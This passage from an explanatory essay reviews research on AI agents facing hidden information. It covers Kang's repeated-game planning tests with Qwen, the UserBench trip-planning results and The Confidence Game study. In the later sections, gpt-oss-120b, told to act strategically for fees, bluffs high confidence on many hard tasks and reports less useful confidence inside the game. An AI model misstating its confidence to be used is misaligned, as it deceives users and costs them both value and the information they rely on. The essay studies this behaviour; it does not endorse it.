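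The agent also needs a finite set of candidate strategies that includes the partner's actual one. Play has to reveal enough for the agent to rule out every strategy that would call for a different response. The theorem excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where predicting well and responding well can conflict. If these conditions hold for every agent, play eventually comes close to some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. As in Kalai and Lehrer's result, that equilibrium can be a poor one.

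In an extension to private payoffs, agents learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations. They still never learn what the partner wants, so the result doesn't help an assistant whose job is to serve the partner's preferences.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a market with a seller of uncertain quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds. The model used one of three procedures: choosing an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off; predicting the partner's next action and responding to it; or inferring the partner's strategy from a menu and simulating the consequences of several plans. All three received the same information about the game. The table gives the range across the five games of how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium or a particular cooperative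 plan:

| Procedure | Any equilibrium, payoffs given | Cooperative plan, payoffs given | Cooperative plan, own payoffs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer and plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is a poor measure of welfare because it also counts mutual defection as a success. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, and every other outcome gives the players a total of 0. The simpler procedures never produced mutual cooperation in the final rounds of the test in the second column, so each pair earned a total of 0 in each of those rounds instead of 6.

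The third procedure closed this gap, but its instructions described the cooperative plan and told each model to expect its partner to follow it. Kang presents this as a test of whether the model can carry out a plan when it has favourable beliefs about its partner. The two surgeons would also have had no trouble if the hospital had told both of them to expect a cautious colleague. The model needed no extra training, but it needed a menu of strategies and a planning procedure that Kang built around it.

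The partners in Kang's study were also copies of the same model with the same instructions. The *Overcooked* agents also played well with copies of themselves. An agent made by another company, or a person, might use a strategy that isn't among the listed candidates.

### Users who don't state their preferences

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a task in which the user's preferences are hidden. The model has to plan a trip for a user simulated by GPT-4o, who at first says only where and when they want to travel and what they need to book, such as a flight and a hotel. The user expresses other preferences indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule.

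The user reveals a preference when the model asks about the right subject, and volunteers one after several turns without progress. The model can also search a database. For each part of the trip, the database contains one best option, three other acceptable ones, ten that violate a preference and five that are irrelevant. The best option scores 1, the other acceptable ones score 0.8 and the rest score 0.

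Qian and colleagues tested eleven models. In the main test, the model could recommend only one option for each part of the trip. In a second test, it could recommend several, and only the best of them counted. Some of the results were:

| Model | Preferences uncovered by asking, one option | All preferences uncovered, one option | Score, one option | Score, several options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
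| GPT-4o | 24% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 34% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 22% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 14% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The models asked questions, but most were not useful. Across the eleven models, only 11% to 34% of messages to the user in the main test succeeded in probing a preference. As a result, users got worse trips. Eight models chose an acceptable option less than 22% of the time, while someone who searched correctly and then picked at random would do so about 21% of the time.

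A model with full knowledge of the user could score 1, so GPT-4o fell short by 0.67 in the main test. Little of this shortfall is a cost of not knowing in the strict sense, because a good questioner could uncover most of what matters. Even the hardest trips involve only 12 preferences, the conversation can last 20 turns, and the user answers relevant questions. The models resemble the assistant who kept guessing although the tea drinker complained. They also lost some points because they made invalid searches and the database sometimes returned corrupted results.

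The last column shows another way to deal with a hidden preference, which is to offer several options and let the user choose. When GPT-4o could do this, it uncovered only 15% of preferences, down from 27%, but its score more than doubled. This approach can be sensible, but the score assumes that the user finds the best option without effort, and real users may not want to compare a dozen hotels.

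All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Developers can also train models to ask questions. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight training environments with simulated users, including one based on Qian and colleagues' travel task and another for clarifying questions.

Training of this kind could repeat the mistake of self-play on a larger scale. A simulated user who answers every relevant question and never gets annoyed rewards a model for asking more than a real person would tolerate. It also gives the model no practice with people who stop saying what matters to them, like the software team in Çelikok and colleagues' story.

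### When the user doesn't know the AI's type

Users also have to guess what an AI system is trying to achieve. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI to do it. If she does it herself, she always succeeds and ends up with 0.5. She pays 0.1 to delegate and receives 1 if the AI succeeds. The AI succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so she should delegate only the easy ones. Only the AI can tell which tasks are easy, and it reports high or low confidence before she decides.

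The AI is either honest and reports the truth, or strategic and says whatever earns it the most fees over two rounds, which it collects even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or how able it is. A high-ability AI finds 80% of tasks easy, and a low-ability AI finds 20% easy. The user has to delegate a task to find out whether the AI would succeed at it.

Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the user trusted every report, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a report of high confidence, so a strategic AI could bluff without damaging its reputation. In some equilibria, an AI also reports low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks honest AIs are a minority.

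A bluff can hurt the user in two ways. The study's payoffs give these averages for a single round, if the user knows the AI's ability:

| | High ability | Low ability |
|---|---|---|
| User does everything herself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI reports honestly | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| AI always reports high confidence, and she believes it | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| AI always reports high confidence, and she knows this | 0.61 | 0.50 |

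With a low-ability AI, a trusting user loses 0.36 compared with what she would get from honest reports. She could recover 0.31 of this by ignoring the reports and doing every task herself. Arghal and colleagues call this recoverable part *exploitation*. The remaining 0.05 is *destroyed information*, which she cannot recover by being sceptical because the reports no longer show which tasks are easy. With a high-ability AI, the entire loss of 0.09 is destroyed information.

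Arghal and colleagues then gave the AI's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it that it was strategic and had high ability, and gave it its probability of success at each task. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and weights on the two rounds, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. Where theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated the user's trust. It predicted that she would delegate after about 68% of high reports when she was certain to do so.

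The model also answered real mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy was 0.73. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, and its confidence reports became less useful. When the model reported a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside it.

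Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm by combining the bluffing measured in the first experiment with a user whose behavior they calculated. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. Destroyed information accounts for 71% of that loss and exploitation for 29%. The share from destroyed information rises from 59% when she gives the AI a 10% chance of being honest to 95% when she gives it a 90% chance.

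This split does not isolate the loss from not knowing the AI's type. The sophisticated user in the calculation knows how strategic AIs report, but not whether she is dealing with one. If she could recognise the honest ones, she could trust their reports and recover some of the information counted as destroyed. But even if she knew that an AI was strategic, she still wouldn't know which tasks were easy. Removing that loss requires changing what the AI gains from being used.

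The experiment shows how one model behaves when told to be strategic and earn fees, not how often assistants overstate their confidence in ordinary use. Its user was a formula, and Kang's models and those in the travel test also dealt only with other programs. None of the three studies measured how much users of a deployed assistant lose because of hidden preferences or motives.

A more capable AI does less damage by bluffing, because more of the tasks it takes on are easy. If every AI is strategic, the trusting user's loss falls from 562% of the possible gain when all AIs have low ability to 36% when all have high ability. She is better off without any AI unless more than 64% have high ability. When more than 73% do, she does better than a sophisticated user whose beliefs about the AIs are wrong, because the sophisticated user turns down too many AIs that deserve trust.
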